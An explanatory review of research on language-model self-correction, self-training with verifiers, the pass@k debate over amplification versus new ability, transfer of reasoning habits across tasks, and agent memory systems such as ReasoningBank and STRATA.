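1. The model earns a reward for a good second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to what they were before training. It can only improve by learning to revise.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and an equally large penalty for the reverse.

The model practised on its own mistakes, which matter because they differ from those in a fixed set of examples. Kumar's team used an answer key to reward the model during training, but the model did not have one in the final test. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The last row is calculated from the two rates.

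| | Before SCoRe | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Right answers spoiled (*c*) | 30.0% | 2.3% |
| Plateau if the rates stayed constant | 24% | 86% |

Training changed *c* much more than *f*, so the model became somewhat better at fixing errors and far better at keeping right answers. The 86% is not a reliable forecast, because Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction and warned that later rounds might be less effective.

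SCoRe also did well in a comparison that gave both methods the same number of attempts. With 32 attempts at each problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4%. Using half the attempts for first answers and the other half to revise them raised it by 10.5%.

A way to lower *c* with less computation is to revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained small programs to make that choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But the approach is not dependable. On the questions about causes, it blocked every useful revision by another model, whose accuracy would have risen by nearly 28 points if it had revised every answer. Zhang treats the results as exploratory.

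### Whether developers will soon train the weakness away

There is a good argument that poor self-correction is temporary. People catch many of their errors through habits they barely notice, such as stopping to ask whether a result makes sense. Writers seldom describe these habits, so a model that learned mostly from text may have picked up few of them. Kargupta and others (2025) compared people thinking aloud with 18 models on the same problems, and found that the models had useful ways of monitoring their reasoning but often did not use them when needed. If so, a little training might bring out an ability the models already have. Developers also have a commercial reason to try, since a model that stops checking at the right time is cheaper to run.

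SCoRe is strong evidence for part of this view, because it cut the rate at which a model changed right answers to wrong ones by more than 90% without using a larger model. Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, almost never made this mistake in Stav's tests. But the GPT-5 models in Tao's experiment did not consistently benefit from reviewing their answers, so general progress had not removed the weakness by then. None of these studies covers the strongest models available now.

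The share of wrong answers that a model fixes looks harder to improve. Gemini 3 Pro fixed only 9% of its wrong answers on the open BBEH problems, and if the errors of strong models are as deep as *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* suggests, better checking habits will not be enough to fix them. Training may still prevent errors, since Kang's results suggest that a model trained on more checking gives better first answers. Users would then see fewer mistakes, even though the revision step would look just as weak.

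Either way, the improvement would come from training, and repeating the loop afterwards would lead to a higher plateau. The training in SCoRe also needed problems with known answers. For problems without them, developers would have to hope that habits learned in mathematics and programming carry over.

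## Training a model on its own checked answers

Revising an answer does not make a model better at the next question. To make an improvement last, developers can have the model write several answers to each of many problems, then train it on the answers that a verifier marks as correct, along with their working. They then repeat the process with the new model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is similar but also uses the wrong answers, by making them less likely. In both methods, the model learns only from answers it wrote itself.

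*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which each round amplifies the results of the last. Self-improvement therefore compounds by definition, but experiments are needed to show whether actual training loops compound.

### The gap between checking and solving

Like self-correction, the loop depends on answers being easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. If a model solves a kind of problem once in ten tries and a verifier can pick out the correct answer, training on those answers can teach the model to solve it most of the time.

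In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between checking and solving. A computational gap comes from the problem itself, as with the sudoku. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good writing and being able to produce it.

The experimenters studied the factual gap by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed as training continued. When the experimenters taught them a different cure, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. A model in that state that checked its own answers would approve out-of-date ones for the next round of training.

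A factual gap can therefore drive improvement only until the model has learned the facts. A computational gap can last much longer if the verifier is a separate program such as a proof checker, which stays reliable however good the model becomes.

### Why gains shrink as the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, wrote equations for the case in which a model judges its own answers. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is low when the model gives its answers a high probability. Let *S* be the model's uncertainty about an answer it gives straight away. Let *V* be its uncertainty about the answer it selects after writing several, scoring them and discarding those with low scores. The gap is:

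*G* = *S* − *V*

Training reduces both kinds of uncertainty, and a larger gap makes them fall faster. If *t* is the number of passes through the training problems, then:

d*S*/d*t* = −α*E*

d*V*/d*t* = −β*E*

*E* = *kG* − *b*

Here *E* is the push that the gap gives to training, and α and β determine how strongly this push improves solving and checking. The constants *k* and *b* relate the push to the gap, so improvement stops when the gap has shrunk to *b*/*k*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap:

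d*G*/d*t* = −(α − β)*E*

Sun and colleagues assume that solving improves faster than checking, so α is greater than β. The gap then shrinks, which weakens the push, which slows any further improvement. Writing *G*₀ and *S*₀ for the starting values, the solution is:

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ − [α/(α − β)] × (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) × (1 − e^(−*k*(α − β)*t*))

The last bracket rises quickly from 0 and then levels off at 1. For example, suppose *S* starts at 1.0 and *V* at 0.6, *b* is zero, solving improves twice as fast as checking, and the gap halves with each pass:

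| Passes completed | *S* (solving) | *V* (checking) | Gap | Fall in *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Both values approach 0.2. If checking did not improve at all, *S* would stop at 0.6, where *V* began.

The gains level off because the equations assume that α is greater than β, meaning that solving improves faster than checking. If both improved at the same rate, the gap would stay the same and every pass would bring an equal gain. If checking improved faster, the gap would widen and the gains would compound. The equations therefore do not prove that self-training must level off.

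The evidence that improvement levels off comes from experiments with small models from the Phi and Llama families. Over ten passes, an exponential curve explained more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%, but it had trained on those same problems. Many processes slow down this way, so the good fit is only weak evidence that the gap is the cause. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a model can become confident in wrong answers.

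Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On the competition problems, this raised the final accuracy of the two models they tested by a further 1.2 and 3.4 points. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, it barely changed one model's accuracy and slightly lowered the other's. Self-training had already brought both models to about 89% on GSM8K, close to DeepSeek's 91%, so they had little left to learn from its answers.

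### How pass@k separates amplification from new ability

A model that scores higher after self-training may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may solve more reliably what it could already solve occasionally. The second kind of improvement is amplification. To tell them apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability *p*:

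pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any problem in a set. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. The scores would be:

| | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| After training | 54% | 60% | 60% |

Training improves the model's first-attempt results tenfold, but the original model can solve more of the problems if the number of tries, *k*, is large enough. If training had added new ability, the trained model would stay ahead at large values of *k*.

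The measure is informative only for practical numbers of attempts, because with enough attempts even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. A model may also guess a numerical answer by luck. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for lucky guesses by reading the working behind correct answers to the arithmetic problems that models seldom solved. For 24 of the 25 such problems that the original model got right, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

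A model can also gain new abilities without the gains compounding. It might learn to solve ten new problems in one round, five in the next and two in the one after that.

### A small model with an exact checker

Strozzi (2026), *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested whether self-training produced new ability and whether its gains grew. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on a single graphics card. No larger model helped, so any improvement had to come from the self-training loop.

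The tasks resembled FlashFill, a spreadsheet feature that works out a rule from examples. If a user changes "Ada Lovelace" to "A. Lovelace", for instance, it can do the same to a whole column of names. To make a task, Strozzi's software wrote a short random program, ran it on made-up names, dates, email addresses and codes, and hid the program. The model received two of the resulting input-output pairs and had to write a program that also worked on the rest. Such tasks are easy to make but hard to solve, and running the model's program shows exactly whether it is right.

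In each round, the model attempted new tasks and then trained on the programs it wrote that passed. It never trained on the hidden programs. Strozzi measured progress on two fixed sets of 200 tasks, an easy set like the tasks the model had practised and a hard set that included longer programs. The table shows how many percentage points each round added to the share of tasks solved within eight attempts.

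| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set, one training run | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Hard set, one training run | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Easy set, average of four runs | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| Hard set, average of four runs | 5.1 | 2.8 |

In the single run, the gain on the hard set grew from 3.2 to 3.9 points, which could have been the start of compounding. Strozzi therefore compared four separate training runs. The average gain shrank on both sets, and no run accelerated.

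The pass@k results point to amplification. These are the percentages of tasks solved in one run:

| | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set, before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| Easy set, after two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Hard set, before self-training | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| Hard set, after two rounds | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model was ahead with eight attempts, but the original model overtook it with 64 on both sets in all four runs. On the easy set, going from 8 attempts to 64 raised the original model's score by 22 points and the trained model's by only 8.5. Training had made the model's usual solutions more frequent and some of its rarer ones harder to find. The number of different correct programs per solved task rose between rounds, so a lack of variety in the training data was not the cause.

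Strozzi attributes the shrinking gains to the model running out of solutions it could reach. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the gains had almost vanished, the easy-set score was still 15 points below what the original model could reach in 64 attempts. The narrowing may have contributed, since a model that keeps producing the same kinds of solution finds fewer new ones to learn from.

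The experiment used one small model, one kind of task and two rounds of self-training, so each run allows only a single comparison between successive gains. The totals also don't rule out that there were a few tasks only the trained model could solve. Strozzi acknowledges that the exact verifier may have kept the gains from compounding, because it approved correct programs but did nothing to encourage exploration of unfamiliar ones. A different verifier, or a stronger model acting as a teacher, might have produced another result.

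### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning produced the same crossover in models of 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems that included pictures. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 percentage points more of one set of quantitative problems before the training than after it. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

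On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly all of those that a trained model could. For two problems examined in detail, the original model gave the trained model's answers a high probability, so it could probably have written them itself. Six versions of reinforcement learning had similar results. By contrast, distillation, which brings in outside knowledge by training a model on worked answers from a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts.

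It is hard to add new ability through reinforcement learning because there is nothing to reward when every attempt fails. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries and writes eight answers to it in each round. The chance that at least one is right is 0.8%, so in more than 99 rounds out of 100 the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning give no reward, and it proposes a curriculum as the remedy.

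The best-known opposing result comes from ProRL, a 2025 method by Liu and others. According to Strozzi's summary, they trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks, while limiting how far it could drift from a reference copy that they periodically reset. The trained model did better than the original at every number of attempts allowed, and solved some problems on which the original always failed. It could also colour larger graphs than it had practised on (colouring a graph means giving neighbouring points in a network different colours).

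Strozzi doubts that a score of zero proves inability. In his experiment, some types of task looked impossible for the original model because it had failed all three or five examples tested, but when he tested more examples, it solved between 5% and 38%. Even 128 failures in a row on one problem are compatible with a success rate of about 2%. This is a fair warning about individual problems, but it does not explain why ProRL's scores rose at large numbers of attempts while those in Yue's experiments fell.

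Amplification may also produce new ability when a problem has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves sub-tasks the model can already solve, and that the model then combines them into solutions it could not produce before. This is plausible because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, so for practical purposes it can't solve it. If training raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about once in three attempts.

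The two sides may therefore be describing different kinds of training. Fairly short training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes known solutions more reliable, while longer training on varied problems can build on that reliability to solve harder ones. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, and ProRL suggests that it can. But ProRL, as Strozzi describes it, is evidence only that training extends what a model can do. It doesn't show that each extension makes the next one larger.

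### When the model marks its own work

All of these methods need a reliable verifier. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model has only its own judgement. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver works out who is which from what they say about each other. With three people there are 8 possible answers, and with eight there are 256.

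A version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights wrote answers to puzzles with two or three people and judged each answer several times. The experimenters then trained it to favour the answers it had mostly approved over those it had mostly rejected. For comparison, they also trained it with true labels, which came from a program that checked the answers against the known solutions. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved on a single attempt, with the settings that worked best overall in each round.

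| Training on puzzles with 2–3 people | All test puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| One round, own judgement | 40.7 | 17.5 |
| Two rounds, own judgement | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Three rounds, own judgement | 44.1 | 19.7 |
| One round, true labels | 46.6 | 21.4 |
| One round of own judgement, then one of true labels | 53.2 | 30.2 |

Self-training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on the larger puzzles, but that accuracy stalled at about 20%. Successive rounds raised overall accuracy by 9.7 points, then 2.6, then 0.8. Adding a round of training on true labels for small puzzles raised accuracy on the larger ones to 30% when it followed one self-marked round, and to 25% when it followed two. The model could still learn something useful from easy problems, but its own marking was too unreliable for it to do so without true labels.

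Self-training also left the share of puzzles solved within 32 attempts largely unchanged, as we would expect from amplification.

Larger models may need true labels less. A 12-billion-weight version of Gemma criticised and rewrote its answers, then trained on the pairs in which it judged that a wrong answer had become right. It scored 52.8% on a logic puzzle, compared with 53.6% for training with true labels. A 1-billion-weight version gained nothing from the same procedure. This is some evidence that checking improves with size, though nearly matching one round of training with true labels on such a puzzle is a modest result.

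The gains were also smaller when the training problems included proofs and open scientific questions. The 4-billion-weight model improved by 1.6 points on one set of mathematics problems and 2.9 on another, but did not improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not distinguish sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, although they could not rule out that the training problems were too different from the tests.

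### The theorems of 2026

The strongest evidence against a low ceiling comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, and the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle. The models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and released 372 results earlier that month. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades. So even if a model's original abilities limit what self-training can achieve, that limit can lie beyond anything people have done, at least where a program can check the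 answer.

A finished proof does not show how much of the ability behind it came from self-training rather than from a larger model, better data or more attempts. An open problem needs only one correct proof, so a model that very rarely succeeds can still produce a theorem if it has a checker and enough attempts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Repeated attempts do not explain most of the 372 results, though, because Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Some of the ability also existed before anyone used it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an observer who noted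 that two models with public chat interfaces could also prove one of the ten results once people asked them to.

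## Whether reasoning habits learned on one task help on others

Self-training makes a model better at the kind of problem it trains on, at least for a few rounds. To see whether it also improves at other tasks, researchers can train it on one task and test it on others, as in a brain-training trial. Gobet and Sala ask of human trials how different the trained and tested tasks are and what the comparison group did in the meantime, and both questions apply here too.

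Training, reflection and notes can all raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to the lesson. Training gives the model practice at putting its answer where the scoring software reads it, reflection gives it extra attempts, and notes give it more text to work from. A fair comparison gives both sides these advantages, so that they differ only in the ingredient being tested. AI studies need no control for expectation, because expecting to improve doesn't make a model try harder.

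| What the researchers are testing | Equivalent of an active control |
|---|---|
| Training in one subject | The same amount of training in another subject |
| Training a model to reflect | An untrained model with the same number of attempts, or the same amount of ordinary training |
| Notes from earlier tasks | Irrelevant notes of the same length |

### Reinforcement learning across subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested whether reinforcement learning in one subject helps in others. They compared 18 openly available models whose developers had disclosed the training data with the models they had started from. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and subjects that depend more on knowledge and judgement, including law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 in the others.

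The average loss comes from three of the 18 models, which each lost more than 20 points outside their own subjects. The other 15 gained 1.3 points there on average. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own subjects.

Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, and those trained only on programming gained 9.5 in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. But on the third group of tests, models trained in either subject or both lost 0.3 points on average. These results roughly fit Thorndike's theory of shared elements, since mathematics and programming both involve exact steps towards an answer that is right or wrong.

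The 18 models differed in much more than their training subjects, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 40,000 problems each. The first was trained on mathematics, the second on programming, and the third on reasoning questions from other subjects. All other settings were the same. No copy improved significantly overall on the tests outside its own subject. The mathematics copy got better at programming, but the mathematics and programming copies both got worse at the knowledge questions.

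Because the three copies did the same amount of training, each is an active control for the others. The third copy improved significantly at mathematics without practising any, so some of the mathematics copy's gain may also have come from learning something other than mathematics. Either copy might, for instance, have learned to finish its answers within the length limit. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that less structured reasoning already includes the skills that mathematics needs, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

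The third copy also got significantly worse at the knowledge questions, which were the closest to its own training. This weakens the evidence that mathematics fails to transfer to law. If direct practice doesn't help with a test either, the problem may lie in the test or the model. A small model may lack the facts it needs about law or medicine, and reinforcement learning on its own answers does little to supply them. Some scores were also too low to measure reasoning. Before training, one model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions normally answered yes, no or maybe, so guessing should have scored about a third.

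When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different model, which had 3 billion weights, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.4 points in other subjects. The original model had lost 1.8 points in other subjects. With both models, the gain was much larger in mathematics.

### Rewarding the reflection instead of the answer

In those experiments, the models practised solving problems, and any skill at reviewing their work was incidental. Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, tried to train reflection directly:

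1. The model attempts a task, and a verifier judges whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
3. It tries again with the reflection in view.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, training makes the words of the reflection more likely, but not the words of the answer.

They rewarded only the reflection, hoping to teach the model to reflect in general instead of teaching it the task. They trained four small models to choose the right software function for a request and fill in its inputs, and six on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The table shows these models' averages in percentage points.

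| | Function calling | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in first-attempt accuracy after training | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Benefit of reflecting and retrying, before training | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Benefit of reflecting and retrying, after training | 4.7 | 8.6 |

Reflection became more useful, but most of the improvement was in the models' first answers, before they had reflected. Kang found the same when training models on worked solutions with more checking. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practising reflection improved the models' reasoning more generally.

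If training had improved the models' reasoning in general, they should also have done better on other tests. Bensal and colleagues gave all ten models four general benchmarks, and 37 of the 40 scores changed by less than a point. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, so better reasoning should have helped most clearly with school arithmetic, but five of the six models trained on Countdown got slightly worse at GSM8K. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, lost about two points on GSM8K and another two on harder mathematics.

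Bensal and colleagues ran these benchmarks to check that the models had not forgotten other skills, and they left transfer between tasks to later work. The benchmarks tested ordinary answers, so the models might still have written better reflections on unfamiliar tasks. They also compared the trained models with untrained ones, some much larger, rather than with models given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore can't show that rewarding reflections works better than rewarding right answers.

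### A reflector that writes instructions for new tasks

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) tested trained reflection on unfamiliar tasks. They used two copies of a model with 7 billion weights. One copy, the actor, plays text games, and its weights never change. The other, the reflector, reads a few of the actor's recent games and rewrites the actor's standing instructions. The actor then plays new games with the new instructions, and the cycle repeats.

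To train the reflector, Shalev and colleagues had it write several sets of instructions after each batch of games. The actor replayed the same batch with each set, and training favoured the sets that worked best. In a simulated house, the training tasks were moving, examining, cleaning and heating objects, while the test tasks were cooling an object and finding two objects. The researchers trained a second group of reflectors on MiniHack, a set of small grid-world games, and tested them on types of MiniHack game they had not seen.

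For comparison, an untrained reflector went through the same ten rounds and read the same number of games. This is a good active control because it differed from the trained reflector only in its lack of training. The table shows success rates for reflectors that read three games at a time.

| Unseen task | Original instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| House: cool an object and put it away | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
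| House: find and place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| MiniHack: find an item and read it | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% |
| MiniHack: zap | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% |

The trained reflectors did better than the untrained ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, including those with reflectors that read five games. On the cooling task, though, an untrained reflector achieved most of the improvement. Shalev and colleagues also reported the best of ten attempts at rewriting the original instructions, which overstates how much both kinds of reflector improved on them.

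Cooling an object is much like heating one, since the house and commands are the same and mainly the appliance differs. MiniHack differs far more from the household tasks, and the results for transfer between them conflict. The MiniHack reflector that read five games at a time beat the untrained one on four of six household tasks and averaged 5.8 points higher across all six. The one that read three games at a time did worse than the untrained one on every task, by 8.5 points on average. Shalev and colleagues think it learned less because, with fewer games per batch, batches in which every alternative instruction failed were more common, and these gave it nothing to learn from. This is plausible, but it still leaves one success and one failure in transferring from MiniHack to the household tasks.

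They also report that the reflectors kept improving the instructions beyond the four rounds in their training data, but their graph shows the best score reached so far, which can't go down. About half of the best instructions in the house came after round four, as did about a third in MiniHack. If all ten rounds were equally good, about 60% would come after round four by chance, or somewhat fewer because ties went to the earlier round. The loop evidently still worked after round four, but these shares don't show that later rounds were better. The strongest hint of continued improvement is that five of 20 runs in the house, with reflectors reading three games, produced their best instructions in the tenth round.

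### Predicting one's own behaviour

A reflector has to know something about how a model behaves to give useful advice about it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) measured how well models predict their own behaviour. In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would not change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

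A model can score well on such questions without any self-knowledge. If edits change its answer only 5% of the time, it will be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than a simple rule based on its overall behaviour, such as always giving the most common answer.

They used reinforcement learning to train three open models on a mixture of such questions, and all three improved on problems from sources outside the training data. Training on one kind of question, such as whether an edit would change the answer, often helped with other kinds, such as how likely the model was to be right. But the benefit depended on which kind the model had practised. Training on long conversations made two of the models better at short questions and the third, Qwen3-8B, worse at them.

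The researchers also asked the trained models to predict one another. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although in one other pairing the models had an advantage at predicting themselves. So at least some of what transferred was probably general knowledge of how language models behave, which is useful but does not require a model to observe its own reasoning.

There is also evidence that models have a general habit of reflecting. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that before any reinforcement learning, a small model reconsidered its work in 0.6% of its answers to mathematics problems. When they inserted the start of another model's reasoning, the figure rose to 18.6%. They then found a pattern of internal activity associated with reflection. Strengthening it made models reflect more and weakening it made them reflect less,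 and the same pattern worked in both mathematics and science. They identified reflection mainly by the word "wait". The pattern affects whether a model stops to reconsider, but finding the mistake may still depend on knowing the subject.

### How an agent stores and finds a strategy

Developers can also leave the weights alone and store lessons as text. Systems differ in their details, but most follow these steps:

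1. An agent attempts some tasks, and a verifier judges each attempt.
2. A model reads the record of each attempt and writes a memory, such as a list of commands or a general lesson.
3. Software converts the memory into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
4. When a new task arrives, the software makes an embedding of the task, or of a short plan for solving it, and looks for the closest memories.
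5. The system adds those memories to the agent's instructions.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the lists' overall sizes. The answer is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

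ReasoningBank, a 2025 method by Ouyang and others, stores general strategies drawn from both successes and failures. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other kinds of memory. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 76.8% to 91.0% in the household games and from 24.7% to 32.9% on a set of web tasks. A plain list of summaries of earlier attempts, a fairly good active control, reached 82.4% and 30.7%, so almost any record of similar work would have produced most of the gain on the web tasks. In both cases, the agent built its memory on the same benchmark that tested it, so this is near transfer.

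Larger gains can still involve no transfer between tasks. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a package of instructions and programs for a task and revises it after repeated tests on that same task. The packages raised the task completion rate by 40.5 percentage points, to 71.1%. Packages written by one model also helped six other models, by about 35 to 44 points, but each package was still used on the task it was written for.

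### Notes from other kinds of programming

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's memories from one kind of programming help it with another. They used six benchmarks, with tasks that included solving competition puzzles, repairing real software and reproducing results from astrophysics papers. On each benchmark, the agent could use only memories from the other five, and the software chose three of these for each task.

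The researchers stored the same experience in four formats. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved with each.

| Memory | What it contains | Within three attempts | On a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| Trajectory | The task, the commands and their results | 53.4% | 43.8% |
| Workflow | A goal and a reusable series of commands | 53.8% | 44.9% |
| Summary | An account of the attempt and why it succeeded or failed | 54.6% | 45.1% |
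| Insight | A general lesson, without the details of the task | 56.0% | 45.4% |

With insights, the score within three attempts rose from 0.523 to 0.560. The benchmark scores imply that the agent solved 275 of the 491 tasks instead of 257, and seven of the 18 extra tasks came from the astrophysics benchmark. On a single attempt, the gain was about half as large, at 1.9 points. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points within three attempts.

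Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify how the memory helped on tasks that the agent solved only with insights. Algorithmic strategies, or specific methods of computing an answer, accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. The rest came mainly from working habits such as inspecting the code first, making small changes and testing them. After one competition puzzle, for example, the agent wrote itself a note to check small fixes with a few quick tests. It later followed this advice while repairing Django, a widely used program for building websites, and fixed an error that it had failed to fix without the note.

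The classification probably overstates how much the notes helped, because an agent that retries a task will sometimes succeed by luck, and GPT-5 would still have had to explain how the memory helped. But the general finding is plausible, because testing a change is useful in almost any programming task, while a method for one puzzle seldom suits another.

The tasks were more alike for the agent than they would be for a programmer, who would find a competition puzzle and a repair to a large piece of software quite different jobs. Every task was programming, and the agent used the same command-line program each time. Some of the helpful notes covered practical matters, such as how to submit an answer or write a file safely, and would be useless for a legal question.

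Kim and colleagues compared the agent with one that had no notes, which is a passive control. They did not test irrelevant notes of equal length, but the trajectories partly fill that role because they also gave the agent text from earlier tasks. On a single attempt, the agent scored 1.6 points higher with insights than with trajectories, nearly as large a gain as insights gave over no notes. Extra text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. However, the comparison with trajectories may overstate the benefit of insights, because a trajectory can mislead the agent in a way that irrelevant text might not.

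In another test, Kim and colleagues kept the format the same and divided the insights by how easily a model could guess the original task from them. On three benchmarks, the more general insights led to an average score of 53.4%, compared with 52.3% for the more specific ones. The difference is small, but it again favours general advice for unfamiliar tasks.

More surprisingly, the agent did better with memories from other benchmarks (63.0%) than with ReasoningBank's memories from the same benchmark (60.1%). This does not show that far transfer is stronger than near transfer, because the agent could choose from 431 memories in the first case and 97 in the second. Kim and colleagues found that larger collections gave better results, presumably because they were more likely to contain something useful.

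### When a stored procedure does harm

Some memories made the agent worse. When its memories were trajectories, its score on a benchmark of command-line tasks fell from 31.5% to 27.0%. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to write a complete file for a task in the programming language R. It did the same in a C++ project and overwrote existing files without checking how they fitted together. Another agent had a note to check that its data were in place before a long experiment, and took this as a reason to run only a short trial, although the task called for fully trained models.

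Gick and Holyoak found that people make the first kind of mistake too. The second is harder to prevent because the note was sensible and the agent misapplied it. Notes about testing could also make an agent overconfident when it passed its own quick checks but ignored the task's requirements.

The worst loss in the STRATA experiments came from Hermes, an open-source agent that stores concrete procedures. The loss occurred on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks where scores can be negative. For a group of tasks about finding living things, Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent with no memory solved the task.

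Zhu and colleagues designed STRATA to prevent this. It stores single actions, procedures for whole tasks, and general principles for families of tasks. It also links procedures that have opposite goals, and when it retrieves one, it warns the agent not to confuse that procedure with the other. With the stronger of two DeepSeek models, these warnings raised STRATA's ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7. An agent without memory scored 80.6, so STRATA's memory helped on this benchmark only when it included the warnings.

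This is a fair test of the warnings because everything else in the system stayed the same, but it covered only 23 tasks. It also doesn't show that an agent can learn by itself which experiences conflict, because the researchers supplied the list of opposites. The list had two pairs, heating/cooling and creating/deleting, and neither obviously covers the search for living things on which Hermes failed.

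STRATA also did slightly better when it deleted its less useful procedures, averaging 72.9 compared with 70.7 when deletion was turned off. Without deletion, it gave the agent about twice as many lines of notes per task. Kim found that larger collections help, but Kim's agent always received three memories, so a larger collection gave it a better choice without giving it more to read.

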